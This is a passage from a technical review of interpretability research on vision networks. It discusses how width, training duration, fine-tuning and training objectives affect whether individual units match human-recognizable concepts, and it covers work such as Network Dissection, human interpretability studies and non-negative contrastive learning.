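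A calculation like the one for duplicate detectors roughly shows how this mechanism would depend on width. Suppose each of 100 features aligns with one unit at random. In a layer of 256 units, about 32% of the features would share a unit with at least one other feature. The figure would be 12% with 768 units and 5% with 2,048. A shortage of units could not explain any of this sharing, because even the narrowest layer has more than twice as many units as features.

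Both accounts therefore predict that a wider layer has a larger share of units with a single feature. Once a layer has a unit for every feature, polysemantic units should disappear if a shortage of units is the only cause, but they should only become rarer if chance is also a cause. Researchers choose the number of features in a toy network but don't know the number in a vision network, so a polysemantic unit in a wide vision layer could come from either mechanism. The random model also overstates the number of polysemantic units if training can separate features that start out sharing a unit.

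### What wide networks do with extra units

If extra units relieved a shortage, a trained network should use them for something new. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) measured how many extra units a network could do without. They trained networks, including ResNet-18 on ImageNet and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, at a quarter, half, one, two and four times their normal width. None of the networks lost accuracy as width increased.

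Casper and colleagues counted two kinds of dispensable unit. A unit is prunable if switching it off has little effect on the output. They estimated the number of prunable units by switching off random units until more than 20% of the predicted labels changed. A unit is redundant if its activations can be computed as a weighted sum of those of other units in the layer. They estimated the number of redundant units from the layer's principal components. If 150 components account for 95% of the variance of a 256-unit layer, 106 units count as redundant.

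A unit can be redundant without being prunable. Suppose a wide network has two identical copies of a unit, and the correct input to the next layer is twice that unit's value. The next layer could give the copies weights of 6 and −4, which add up to the correct 2, but removing either copy would leave a large error. A unit that responds to something no other unit captures is not redundant, but it can be pruned if the next layer gives it a weight of zero.

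The table shows the average factor by which the number of units of each kind grew when the width doubled. A factor above 2 means that kind of unit came to make up a larger share of the layer. Each range covers the different networks or settings in one experiment.

| Networks and data | Prunable units | Redundant units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, ImageNet | 3.15 to 3.86 | 1.79 to 2.20 |
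| AlexNet and ResNet-56, CIFAR-10, correct or random labels | 1.97 to 2.69 | 2.21 to 2.59 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, different regularization | 2.70 to 2.93 | 2.17 to 2.39 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, different starting weights | 2.29 to 2.81 | 2.25 to 2.42 |
| Small networks with one hidden layer, artificial data | 2.03 to 2.14 | 2.08 to 2.45 |

If the number of prunable units tripled with each doubling of width, it would grow 81-fold from the narrowest network to the widest, while the total number of units grows 16-fold. Whether a network developed prunable or redundant units depended partly on the size of its random starting weights. In the CIFAR-10 AlexNets, small starting weights led mainly to prunable units. Larger ones led to redundant units, and correlations between units in the last convolutional layer rose clearly with width.

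The number of non-redundant units also grew, but it less than doubled with each doubling of width. For example, if 100 of a layer's 256 units are redundant and that number grows by a factor of 2.2, the doubled layer has 220 redundant units and 292 others, up from 156. Most of the added units, 136 out of 256, are not redundant. Wider networks therefore use some of the added room for new information, as superposition would predict, but the share they use shrinks as width grows.

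Redundancy could plausibly explain the plateau in AlexNet, because copies of a detector don't raise the number of unique detectors. It is also another reason to doubt Yamins and Nayebi's assumption that layers have no redundant units.

But the measure of redundancy can't show that the extra units are copies of single detectors. It describes how much of the activation space a network uses, not how the network places features on units. Rotating a layer leaves the variances of its principal components unchanged, so the rotated layer has exactly as many redundant units by this measure, even if it has far fewer concept detectors. A unit that is a weighted sum of others could even match a concept that none of them matches alone.

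In their one comparison of individual units, Casper and colleagues generated synthetic images that strongly activate units in narrow and wide versions of ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, then measured how much neighbouring pixels in each image differed. They treated smoother images as a sign of more interpretable units. Smoothness differed between narrow and wide networks, but neither consistently produced smoother images across layers. Smoothness is a weak proxy for concept alignment, since a smooth image can mix several concepts and a sharply textured one can show a single material. The result doesn't support the idea that wide layers have cleaner units, but it doesn't test the idea well either.

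### Nine models of different size

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used human judgments instead. They expected that larger networks might be easier to understand, partly because they could give features their own units rather than store them in superposition. Their nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They used two pairs of models to test the effect of more training data. In each pair, one network learned from about a million ImageNet photographs and the other, trained with CLIP, from 400 million captioned images.

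For each model, the researchers chose 84 units at random. A participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that weakly activated it, then decided which of two other images activated it more. Thirty people judged each unit. The full dataset has more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks.

Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, where guessing would give 50%. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and Zimmermann and colleagues consider none of the differences practically relevant. Participants scored lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest architectures, than on GoogLeNet. When the examples were synthetic images instead of photographs, scores were lower for every model tested and tended to be lowest for the models with the highest ImageNet accuracy.

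The comparison between ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, a version with wider layers, tests width fairly directly, and it also showed no relevant difference. The other comparisons mix width with depth, architecture, training data or training method, so they are evidence about scale in general. More training data did change where the interpretable units were. In both CLIP models, units in later layers were clearly easier to understand than those in early layers, while the same architectures trained on ImageNet showed a much weaker pattern.

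These results are compatible with the extra detectors in the wide AlexNets, because Zimmermann and colleagues measured the interpretability of the average unit, while Zhou and colleagues counted the different concepts detected in a layer. If 40% of units match a concept at both widths, a 256-unit layer has about 100 aligned units and a 768-unit layer has about 300. The average unit is equally interpretable in both, but the wider layer will usually cover more concepts. The two studies suggest that width adds detectors mainly by adding units, rather than by making each unit more interpretable.

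The 80% score also exaggerates how well people understood the units. It comes from pairs of photographs with the most extreme activations in the dataset. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, Zimmermann and colleagues also used photographs with less extreme activations, starting with the 99th percentile. Scores dropped sharply for photographs and nearly to chance for synthetic images. The main comparison used only the easy version of the task, so it could have missed an improvement with scale in how units respond to ordinary images.

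Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relation between how rarely a unit is active and how easy it is to understand. This counts against the conjecture that batch normalization reduces concept alignment by making units active more often, although their score measures how predictable a unit is, not whether it matches a labelled concept.

The experiment did not include random directions. Szegedy and colleagues showed that the top images for a random direction can look coherent too, so participants might also have scored above 50% on rotated axes. In a larger network, the gap in scores between units and random directions could grow or shrink while the average score for units stayed at 80%. Testing this would require asking participants about rotated axes from the same layers.

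## Training duration and fine-tuning

Most counts of concept detectors come from networks that have finished training. Counts from snapshots saved during training can show when units start to match concepts and whether longer training strengthens or weakens the match. In 2017, Bau and colleagues plotted these counts over training for conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205, and Zhou and colleagues later published a longer version of the curve.

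### AlexNet over 320 passes through the data

In each iteration, the network learned from a batch of 256 images. Places205 has 2.4 million images, so one pass through them takes about 9,400 iterations.

| Point in training | Iterations | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| One unit already detects snowy mountains | 2,446 | 0.26 |
| Object and part detectors begin to appear | About 10,000 | 1.1 |
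| The baseline network stops | 300,000 | 32 |
| The 2017 curve ends | 2,400,000 | 256 |
| The later curve ends | 3,000,000 | 320 |

Object and part detectors began to appear after about 3% of the baseline's training, when the network had seen most images only once. Zhou and colleagues plot the detector counts and validation accuracy over 3,000,000 iterations, ten times the baseline's training, but they discuss only how detectors emerge, not whether the extra training adds or removes them.

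They also followed six single units. Two of these first detected roads, and later one came to detect cars and the other airplanes. Roads may have been a useful first approximation, since cars are found on roads and runways look like roads.

Zhou and colleagues found that, during training, units in AlexNet's conv5 did not become texture or material detectors before they became object or part detectors. Their development therefore did not follow the order seen across the layers of the trained network, where colours and textures dominate the early layers and objects and parts are more common in the late ones.

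This finding concerns changes between Broden's categories. Roads and cars are both objects, so a unit that switches from one to the other stays in the same category, even if roads are much easier to recognize. Units may therefore still progress from easy concepts to harder ones. The labels also make changes look more abrupt than they are, because each unit is labeled only with its best-scoring concept. If a unit's IoU goes from 0.060 to 0.058 for roads and from 0.055 to 0.062 for cars, its label changes from road to car even though its responses have hardly changed.

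### An automatic score for every unit

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) tracks a deeper network during training with a different measure, the Machine Interpretability Score. In the 2023 comparison of nine models, participants judged from examples which of two new images activates a unit more. The score automates this task by replacing the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

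For the new image that strongly activates the unit, the method computes the average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call this difference Δ₊, and call the same difference for the weakly activating new image Δ₋. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ₊ − Δ₋)/0.16))

and the score is the average of p over 20 tasks. If Δ₊ is 0.3 and Δ₋ is −0.1, p is about 0.92. If the two differences are equal, p is 0.5, the chance level. (The published formula multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so no score could then exceed 0.66, and the published scores are much higher.)

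On units that people had already judged, the score correlates with human performance at 0.80. Even a perfect score would correlate at only about 0.82, because the human answers vary randomly. In a further test, 236 new participants judged the units with the highest and lowest scores in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. As predicted, they did better on the high-scoring units than people had done on random units, and worse on the low-scoring ones.

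Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and computed the average score after each. The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. During the first epoch the average rose to about 0.93, mostly because scores improved in the later layers. It then fell over the rest of training while accuracy kept rising.

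They tentatively suggest that the network first learns simple detectors because these bring the fastest improvement. A unit that responds to blue, for example, helps a little with recognizing fish. Training later replaces such units with more complex ones that are harder for people to understand. The top images of units whose scores fell sharply between the second and the last epoch fit this explanation.

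### Whether the two curves agree

Both studies find that recognizable units form very early in training. One ImageNet epoch has about 1.2 million images, and object detectors began to appear in AlexNet after it had seen roughly twice that many.

After that point, the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a unit changes from detecting blue to detecting dogs. Its interpretability score may fall because blue images look much alike, while dogs differ in pose, colour and background. Network Dissection can count the same unit as a new dog detector. A declining score in ResNet-50 is therefore compatible with a rising number of detectors, though Zimmermann and colleagues did not count detectors.

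The studies seem to disagree about whether simple features come first, but Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over nearly all layers, while Zhou and colleagues made their claim about conv5 alone. Network Dissection may also miss an early colour stage, because its tight threshold favours specific concepts over colours.

Neither study scored random directions at each snapshot, so their curves show when units become recognizable, but not when they become more recognizable than other directions. That comparison matters because some units have coherent top images even before training, as the untrained ResNet-50's above-chance score shows. Bird's small autoencoders showed axis alignment only after training, but nobody appears to have traced its growth in a full-sized vision network.

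Scores decline during training, and among 835 finished networks, Zimmermann and colleagues found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports no correlation between interpretability and performance in six vision transformers, based on more than 15,000 human responses. The results don't conflict if that analysis has one data point per model. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test would probably miss one of −0.5.

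Among the 835 models, layers that were wide relative to the rest of their network had higher average scores, as superposition would predict. Zimmermann and colleagues name depth as a possible confounder. Later layers scored higher than earlier ones over much of the networks' depth, and in many convolutional networks they are also wider. The human comparison of ResNet-50 with its wider version, which avoids this problem, found no relevant difference.

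### Newer evidence from vision transformers

Two studies from August 2026 followed vision transformers through training, but neither counted units that match labelled concepts. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs. At many points in training, they fitted sparse autoencoders to each layer's class token, the vector that the network uses to predict the class. They compared features between layers and epochs by how similarly the features ranked the same images.

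A feature counted as class-specific if its response to every other class was less than half its response to the top one. The share of active features that were class-specific rose from 8% (70 of 825) after one epoch to 27% at epoch 100 and 33% (461 of 1,406) at epoch 300. Most of the specialization therefore happened in the first third of training. In that period, many features also became detectable in earlier layers than before, while few moved to deeper layers.

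These features are directions rather than individual units. The autoencoder could find the same features in a rotated layer by rotating its own weights to match. The result therefore supports the view that features become more specific during training, but it doesn't show whether they move towards the unit axes.

Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, examined single units in OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large transformer trained to match images with captions. They used the hidden units of its MLPs, where GELU acts on each unit separately. At each checkpoint, they showed the network striped patterns at 36 orientations and measured how strongly each unit preferred one of them:

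selectivity = |Σ r(θ)e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

Here r(θ) is the unit's response to stripes at angle θ, shifted so that its lowest value is zero. The factor 2 makes angles that differ by 180 degrees count as the same orientation. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to a single orientation and 0 for one that responds equally to all. To count as selective, a unit needed a higher index than it usually had after the researchers shuffled the orientation labels.

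The early and middle layers ended training with more selective units than in the untrained network. The earliest layers reached this level very early in training, while deep layers gradually lost selectivity. Mohan and colleagues interpret this loss as a shift from orientation to meaning, but they tested the units with striped patterns, which can't show which concepts the units respond to instead. They also didn't compare the MLP units with rotated axes.

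The two studies seem to disagree about which layers settle first. Mohan and colleagues found that the shallowest layers matured earliest, whereas Järve and colleagues found that features in deep layers stabilized earlier and more strongly. The studies measured different things, but the learning rate may also contribute to the disagreement. Järve and colleagues multiplied it by 0.75 for each layer further from the output, so in a network of 12 blocks, the first block's learning rate is about 4% of the last block's (0.75¹¹ ≈ 0.04). The early layers may have settled later because they were learning more slowly.

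### Duration, learning rate and overfitting

A longer training run gives the network more updates, but it usually also repeats each image more times and ends with a lower learning rate. Any of these differences could change the number of detectors.

Neither paper on AlexNet gives the learning-rate schedule for its long run. If the rate fell by a factor of 10 every 100,000 iterations, the learning rates after iteration 300,000 would add up to only 0.1% of the sum before it. The network would then barely change during the last 90% of the run, and a flat curve would be little evidence about the effect of longer training. With a constant rate, the last 2.7 million iterations could change the units considerably.

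In the transformer experiments, Järve and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, to about a quarter of its peak by epoch 200 and about 1% by epoch 280. This schedule would tend to make features look more stable near the end of training even if the network had not reached a lasting solution.

Overfitting occurs when a network adapts to details of its training images that don't help with new ones. It probably didn't cause the first object detectors in AlexNet, because they appeared after about one pass through the data. It doesn't easily explain why ResNet-50's score fell either, because accuracy rose at the same time. It could have affected the AlexNet run after iteration 300,000, when the network saw each image nearly 290 more times.

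One could isolate the effect of training duration by training with a constant learning rate for different lengths of time and ending each run with the same reduction in the rate. Varying the number of training images while keeping the number of updates fixed would show the effect of repeating images. None of these studies ran either experiment.

### Fine-tuning on a new task

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network on a different task. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one AlexNet from ImageNet to Places365 and another from Places365 to ImageNet. Both learned faster than a network trained from scratch and reached almost the same accuracy.

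| | ImageNet to Places365 | Places365 to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Conv5 units that kept their concept | 139 of 256 (54%) | 135 of 256 (53%) |
| Unique object detectors | Fell at first, then kept rising | Fell slowly |
| Examples of changed units | White dogs to waterfalls, dogs to horses, dogs to cows | Hair to dogs |

The changes suit the new tasks. Several units became dog detectors during fine-tuning on ImageNet, which has many dog classes. Horses and cows are useful clues for recognizing the pastures and corrals in Places365. The number of object detectors also moved towards the level typical of the new dataset. AlexNets trained from scratch on Places detect more kinds of object than those trained on ImageNet.

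When a unit's concept changed, the old and new concepts were often visually similar. Of the 117 units that changed between ImageNet and Places365, 47 had old and new concepts with a similar shape, 31 with a similar texture and 18 with a similar colour. Another 13 switched to a similar type of object, and only 8 showed no clear pattern. This makes sense if fine-tuning adjusts a unit's existing weights instead of building a new detector. But Zhou and colleagues don't report how often two randomly chosen concepts would count as similar by these standards, so it is unclear how much of the similarity is due to chance.

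The kept and changed units add up to 256, so every unit in the layer must have had a label. Only 99 of 256 conv5 units passed the IoU cut-off in the AlexNet trained on Places205, so many of the labels in the fine-tuning test were probably weak matches, which small weight updates can easily change. The 54% may therefore understate how stable the true detectors were.

During fine-tuning, some units changed labels several times before settling. The unit that first detected white dogs matched the colour "white" and then the texture "crystalline" before it became a waterfall detector. However, Zhou and colleagues found no such colour or texture stage when training from scratch.

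More than half of the units kept their concept at the same position in the layer. Since the order of units is otherwise arbitrary, the starting weights must largely determine which concept each unit represents. Fine-tuning may therefore preserve axis alignment that the first task produced, but testing this would require rotating the layer before and after fine-tuning.

Mohan and colleagues fine-tuned six vision transformers and measured performance rather than changes in units. They froze the layers below a chosen depth, adapted the rest, and averaged the results over nine visual tasks. Performance was best when adaptation began at or near the layer whose activations most closely reflected differences in orientation. Starting earlier could damage useful low-level structure, while starting near the output left too little of the network free to adapt. They identified the orientation layer from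 similarities between whole activation vectors. Rotating the activation space doesn't change these similarities, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning keeps features on the same units.

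## Supervised and self-supervised training

Fine-tuning changed the labels of nearly half the units in AlexNet's conv5, and several of the new labels suited the new task. The training task therefore seems to influence which concepts a network's units match. Both tasks used supervised training, in which people label every training image, for example with the name of a scene. In self-supervised training, the targets come from the images themselves. For example, a network can learn to restore the colours of a photograph that researchers have turned grey. Comparing the two kinds of training can show whether units match human concepts only when people supply the labels.

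### Twelve tasks without labels

In 2017, Zhou and colleagues ran Network Dissection on 12 self-supervised networks. Eleven were AlexNets or close variants, and one was based on VGG. The networks' training tasks included filling in a missing region of an image, reassembling shuffled pieces of an image, colouring greyscale photographs, following objects through a video, putting video frames in order, and predicting the sound that accompanies a frame. The supervised AlexNets had learned to classify scenes or objects.

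| Training task | What the last convolutional layer detected |
|---|---|
| Classifying scenes (Places365) | The most unique detectors of all |
| Self-supervised tasks in general | Many textures, relatively few objects |
| Colouring grey photographs | Mostly textures, some heads, almost no colours |
| Tracking in videos | Mostly textures |
| Reassembling shuffled pieces | Some objects and parts, including heads |
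| Predicting sound | Some objects and parts |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that units come to represent the concepts a task requires. Recognizing people and cars helps a network predict sound, since both make noise, and recognizing the parts of objects helps it reassemble an image. Textures may be enough for colouring or tracking.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. The colouring network also supports them less than it first appears. It probably lacked colour detectors more because its input was grey than because of what its task required. Although the network was trained to predict colours, a unit could respond to green only by inferring it from something like grass.

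### Scenes, objects and captions

Among supervised networks, training on Places produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet across the architectures that Zhou and colleagues tested. They attribute this to the content of scenes. A bedroom contains a bed, a lamp and perhaps a window, so detectors for all of these help to classify it. An ImageNet photograph usually centres on one object, which the network has to classify.

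The advantage of Places over ImageNet depends partly on the measure. In the earlier object counts for ResNet-152, the ImageNet version had more object-detecting units than the Places version, but those units detected fewer distinct objects. In AlexNet, the Places version had more object-detecting units and detected more distinct objects. Training on scenes appears to increase the variety of objects detected more reliably than the number of aligned units.

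Training on human-written captions, like training on class labels, can produce object detectors. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights to help caption photographs from COCO, which has five such captions per photograph. The ResNet-18 passed its features to a second network, which wrote the caption word by word. Many object detectors appeared in the ResNet-18's last convolutional layer. Since captions name objects, this fits the idea that the concepts units detect depend on the training task. It doesn't show how captions compare with class labels, because Zhou and colleagues report no ResNet-18 classifier trained on the same photographs.

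### Data, accuracy and vocabulary

The AlexNets being compared differ in their training data as well as in the source of their targets. Networks that learn from motion or sound need video, while the supervised networks learned from still photographs. A network whose training data rarely includes beds is unlikely to develop a bed detector, whatever its objective.

The self-supervised networks had also learned less that was useful for recognition. When Zhou and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the last convolutional layer of each network, features from the supervised networks gave much higher accuracy on two scene datasets and one object dataset. Rotating a layer's features doesn't change what a linear classifier can read out, so the self-supervised layers held less information about scenes and objects that a linear classifier could use, whatever the coordinate system. Their lack of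 object detectors may therefore have little to do with whether features align with units.

Networks with more unique object detectors tended to have more accurate features. But the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, so the correlation may mostly reflect the gap between the clusters. It doesn't show that adding detectors to a network would make it more accurate.

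Broden's labels also favour some kinds of training. Only 47 are textures, while hundreds are objects, which limits the number of unique detectors in a layer that specializes in textures. For example, a layer with 150 texture detectors and 20 object detectors has more aligned units than a layer with 30 texture detectors and 100 object detectors (170 against 130). But the first layer can have at most 67 unique detectors, while the second can have up to 130.

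Many of Broden's labels come from ADE, a collection of scene photographs with outlined objects, so they suit networks trained on Places. Networks trained on ImageNet may learn distinctions finer than the labels. If a unit perfectly outlines a dog breed that makes up 3% of the labelled dog pixels, its IoU with "dog" is 0.03, so Network Dissection does not count it as a detector.

Zhou and colleagues report rotation tests only for supervised AlexNets, so it is also unclear how many detectors in the self-supervised networks would remain after a rotation. A network with few detectors could still have strongly preferred axes.

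### Adding labels to the same network

In a later study, *UniMoCo*, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021) avoided several of these problems by varying the share of labelled images while keeping the architecture and photographs the same. They trained ResNet-50 networks on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. They built on MoCo v2, a self-supervised contrastive method. A contrastive network learns to give similar output vectors to images that belong together (positives) and different vectors to other images (negatives).

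In MoCo v2, the only positive for an image is another randomly altered version of the same image. The negatives come from a stored list of 65,536 other images. UniMoCo also stores their labels, if they have any, and treats images of the same class as positives. When every image has a label, an image has about 66 such positives on the list, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Without labels, the method is identical to MoCo v2. The loss is

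loss = log(1 + Σ Σ e^(s⁻ − s⁺))

where s⁺ is the similarity between the image and a positive, s⁻ is its similarity to a negative, and the sums run over all pairs of a positive and a negative. The loss falls as the positives become more similar to the image than the negatives are.

Dai and colleagues used labels for 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of the images and ran Network Dissection on ResNet-50's last group of convolutional layers. The total number of detectors rose with the share of labeled images, but the number of unique detectors showed no clear trend and was highest at 10%. If both results hold up, labels mainly added units for concepts that the layer already covered. However, Dai and colleagues appear to have trained one network per setting, so small differences in the unique count may be due to chance.

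A ResNet-50 trained on all the labels with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, had fewer detectors in total than the network trained without any labels.

| Training | Labels used | Accuracy of a linear classifier on the features |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (MoCo v2) | None | 71.1% |
| Contrastive (UniMoCo) | All | 76.4% |
| Cross-entropy | All | 76.5% |

The two networks trained on all the labels were almost equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain why the contrastive one had more concept detectors. The contrastive networks trained for 800 passes through the data, apparently much longer than the cross-entropy network, so the cause could be the training time rather than the loss. Even so, the result weakens the 2017 conclusion that self-supervision is much worse at producing concept detectors. That conclusion may apply mainly to the tasks and networks of the time.

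### Losses that are unchanged by rotation

The choice of objective could affect concept alignment in two ways. It could change which features a network learns, or it could favour particular axes for them. For the output of a contrastive network, the second possibility is easy to check. A common form of the loss for one positive is

loss = −log [ e^(z·z⁺) / (e^(z·z⁺) + Σ e^(z·z⁻)) ]

Here z is the output vector for an image, z⁺ is the vector for its positive, and the sum runs over the vectors z⁻ of the negatives. The loss depends on the vectors only through their dot products. Rotating all of them by the same matrix Q gives

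(Qz)·(Qz⁺) = zᵀQᵀQz⁺ = z·z⁺

and the same holds for every negative. For example, take z = (1, 0), z⁺ = (0.8, 0.6) and one negative, z⁻ = (0, 1). The dot products are 0.8 and 0, and the loss is about 0.37. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the vectors into (0.71, 0.71), (0.14, 0.99) and (−0.71, 0.71). The dot products are still 0.8 and 0, so the loss is still 0.37, although the first image now activates two units equally instead of only one.

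Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, prove that rotating a network's outputs does not change any loss that depends only on the dot products or distances between them. Most contrastive losses are of this kind. A network whose final layer is linear can produce any rotated version of its output, so these losses do not favor putting one feature on each unit.

A classifier doesn't favour particular axes in its last hidden layer either. Each class score is a linear readout of that layer, so rotating the readout weights along with the layer leaves the score unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that cross-entropy is a special case of the contrastive loss, in which each image is paired with the weight vector of its class instead of with another image.

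Cross-entropy singles out the axes of the class scores, since each score belongs to one class. With two classes, scores of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of about 88%. After the scores are rotated by 45 degrees, both are about 1.41 and the probability is 50%. But the weights between the hidden layer and the scores can compensate for a rotation of the hidden layer, so singling out the score axes doesn't by itself fix the hidden layer's axes.

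Neither objective therefore explains why features align with units in the layers researchers usually examine. In AlexNet's conv5, a ReLU singles out the unit axes whether the network learns to classify scenes or to colour photographs. Differences in detectors between such networks must have another source, such as the images, the features useful for the task, or how well training worked. The objective can still change which features align with units, because different losses produce different gradients.

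### Removing the freedom to rotate

A contrastive loss has no preferred axes, so researchers can use a contrastive network's output to test the effect of an elementwise nonlinearity. Wang and colleagues added a ReLU to the output and kept the loss the same, which made all output values zero or positive. Most rotations would make some of these values negative, so the network could no longer produce those rotated outputs.

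The constraint also encourages sparse activations. A contrastive loss pushes down the dot products of unrelated images. Without the ReLU, two images can share active units and still have a dot product of zero, because positive and negative terms cancel, as in (1, 1)·(1, −1) = 0. When no value is negative, the dot product is zero only if the images share no active units.

Wang and colleagues derive when this fixes the axes completely. They assume that images belong to hidden classes, such as types of car, and that the layer has one unit per class. They also assume that the two images in a positive pair come independently from the same hidden class. One optimal solution for a particular contrastive loss is then

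φⱼ(x) = P(class j | x) / √P(class j)

so each unit's value is proportional to the probability that image x belongs to one class. The solution is unique, apart from the order of the units, if every class has at least one image that belongs only to that class.

To see why, suppose that some orthogonal matrix T turns this solution into another. For an image that belongs only to class j, φ has a single non-zero value, so T maps it to a positive multiple of column j of T. The result can't contain negative values, so neither can the column. The same holds for every column. The columns are also perpendicular, and two perpendicular vectors without negative values can't both be positive in the same position. With as many columns as positions, each column must have exactly one non-zero value, so T can only reorder the units.

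Without unmixed images, a ReLU may not prevent rotation. For example, if a layer produced only the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), rotating them by 20 degrees in either direction would leave all values positive, so the ReLU wouldn't change them.

### What the added ReLU changed

Wang and colleagues compared SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, with its non-negative version on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. About 90% of the output values for an image were zero in the non-negative version, compared with almost none in SimCLR. The images that activated a given unit also belonged to the same class more often than in SimCLR, where the images that most strongly activated a unit often came from unrelated classes.

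Discarding units gives a more direct sign that the axes had become special. Wang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on all 2,048 outputs, on 512 random outputs, and on the 512 outputs with the highest average activation, calculated after scaling each image's vector to length 1.

| Outputs used | SimCLR | With ReLU on the output |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| 512 at random | 66.2% | 64.3% |
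| 512 most active | 66.5% | 68.9% |

In SimCLR, it hardly matters which outputs remain, as expected if the information is spread evenly over the axes. In the non-negative version, a random selection lowers performance by 4.6 percentage points, but the most active quarter of the outputs performs as well as the whole layer, so the useful information is concentrated in some of the units. Part of this difference may come from units that are rarely or never active, since a random selection would include many of them.

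The improvement doesn't extend to all units. Wang and colleagues measured how much information each unit provides about an image beyond what the other units provide. This score rose from 0.69 to 3.87 for the top 100 units, but the average over all units barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.48.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10, counting all images of the same class as positives. With the ReLU, most of the activity fell on ten units, the same as the number of classes, while without it activity was similar across units. This matches the theory well, but it only demonstrates class selectivity, and they didn't test whether units align with the wider range of concepts in Broden.

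The experiment supports the explanation based on elementwise nonlinearities, because the loss had no preferred axes and adding one ReLU was enough to make the unit axes special. This also explains why the effect can be absent at the output of a contrastive network but present in its earlier layers, which have ReLUs. Many contrastive networks add a small network called a projector between those layers and the loss. Wang and colleagues took the outputs in the table from the projector, but used the layer below it for their main accuracy tests because that layer's features work better on new tasks.

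### Six vision transformers in 2026

More recent work compares the features of vision transformers instead of their units. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested two supervised models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, and four foundation models, which are trained for use on many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images without labels, while CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

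For each model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the last layer, using the ImageNet training photographs. The autoencoder represented each image patch with 38 active features out of 3,840 for ViT-S or 7,680 for the other models. For each of 559 photographs, they then chose the three features that contributed most to the model's classification. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model.

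Participants saw an explanation of a feature that consisted of a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps showing where it is active. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

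The localizability score for a click depends on p, the share of pixels in the new photograph's heatmap with a lower value than the clicked pixel, and on m, the same share for the heatmap's average value:

s = 0.5 × p/m if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

If m is 0.7, a click with p = 0.94 scores 0.9 and one with p = 0.35 scores 0.25. A pixel of average activation scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5m, or 0.4 in this example, and even less on heatmaps with a small bright region, where m is higher. This puts models with such heatmaps at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why they did well.

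The researchers used a separate CLIP model to score how well each description matched the relevant parts of the nine photographs. This plausibility score has a chance level of 0.19. They also measured how similarly different people described the same feature. The table gives the median for each model, with localizability multiplied by 100.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions |
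|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on every measure. Participants' confidence matched these scores poorly. They were most confident about DINOv2, whose features had the lowest localizability and agreement.

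The size of the gap depends on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 fell from 6.4 points to 1.4. DINOv3 and CLIP also overtook ViT-S.

### Why the supervised features scored higher

Colin and colleagues found that models with more local features had higher scores. A local feature is active in a small part of the image, which gives people something definite to point at or name. They measured locality from the heatmap values x with

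H = (√n − |x|₁/|x|₂) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels, |x|₁ is the sum of the values, and |x|₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if all pixels have the same value and 1 if only one pixel is active. With four pixels, two of them equally active, it is about 0.59. Across the six models, locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with the plausibility of descriptions and 0.82 with agreement between them.

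DINOv3, whose training explicitly promotes local features, did better than DINOv2 on all three measures, so locality is plausibly part of the explanation. However, locality and localizability both come from heatmaps made with the same method, so they are not independent. Models whose similarity judgments matched people's broad categories also tended to score higher, and six models are too few to separate this influence from that of locality.

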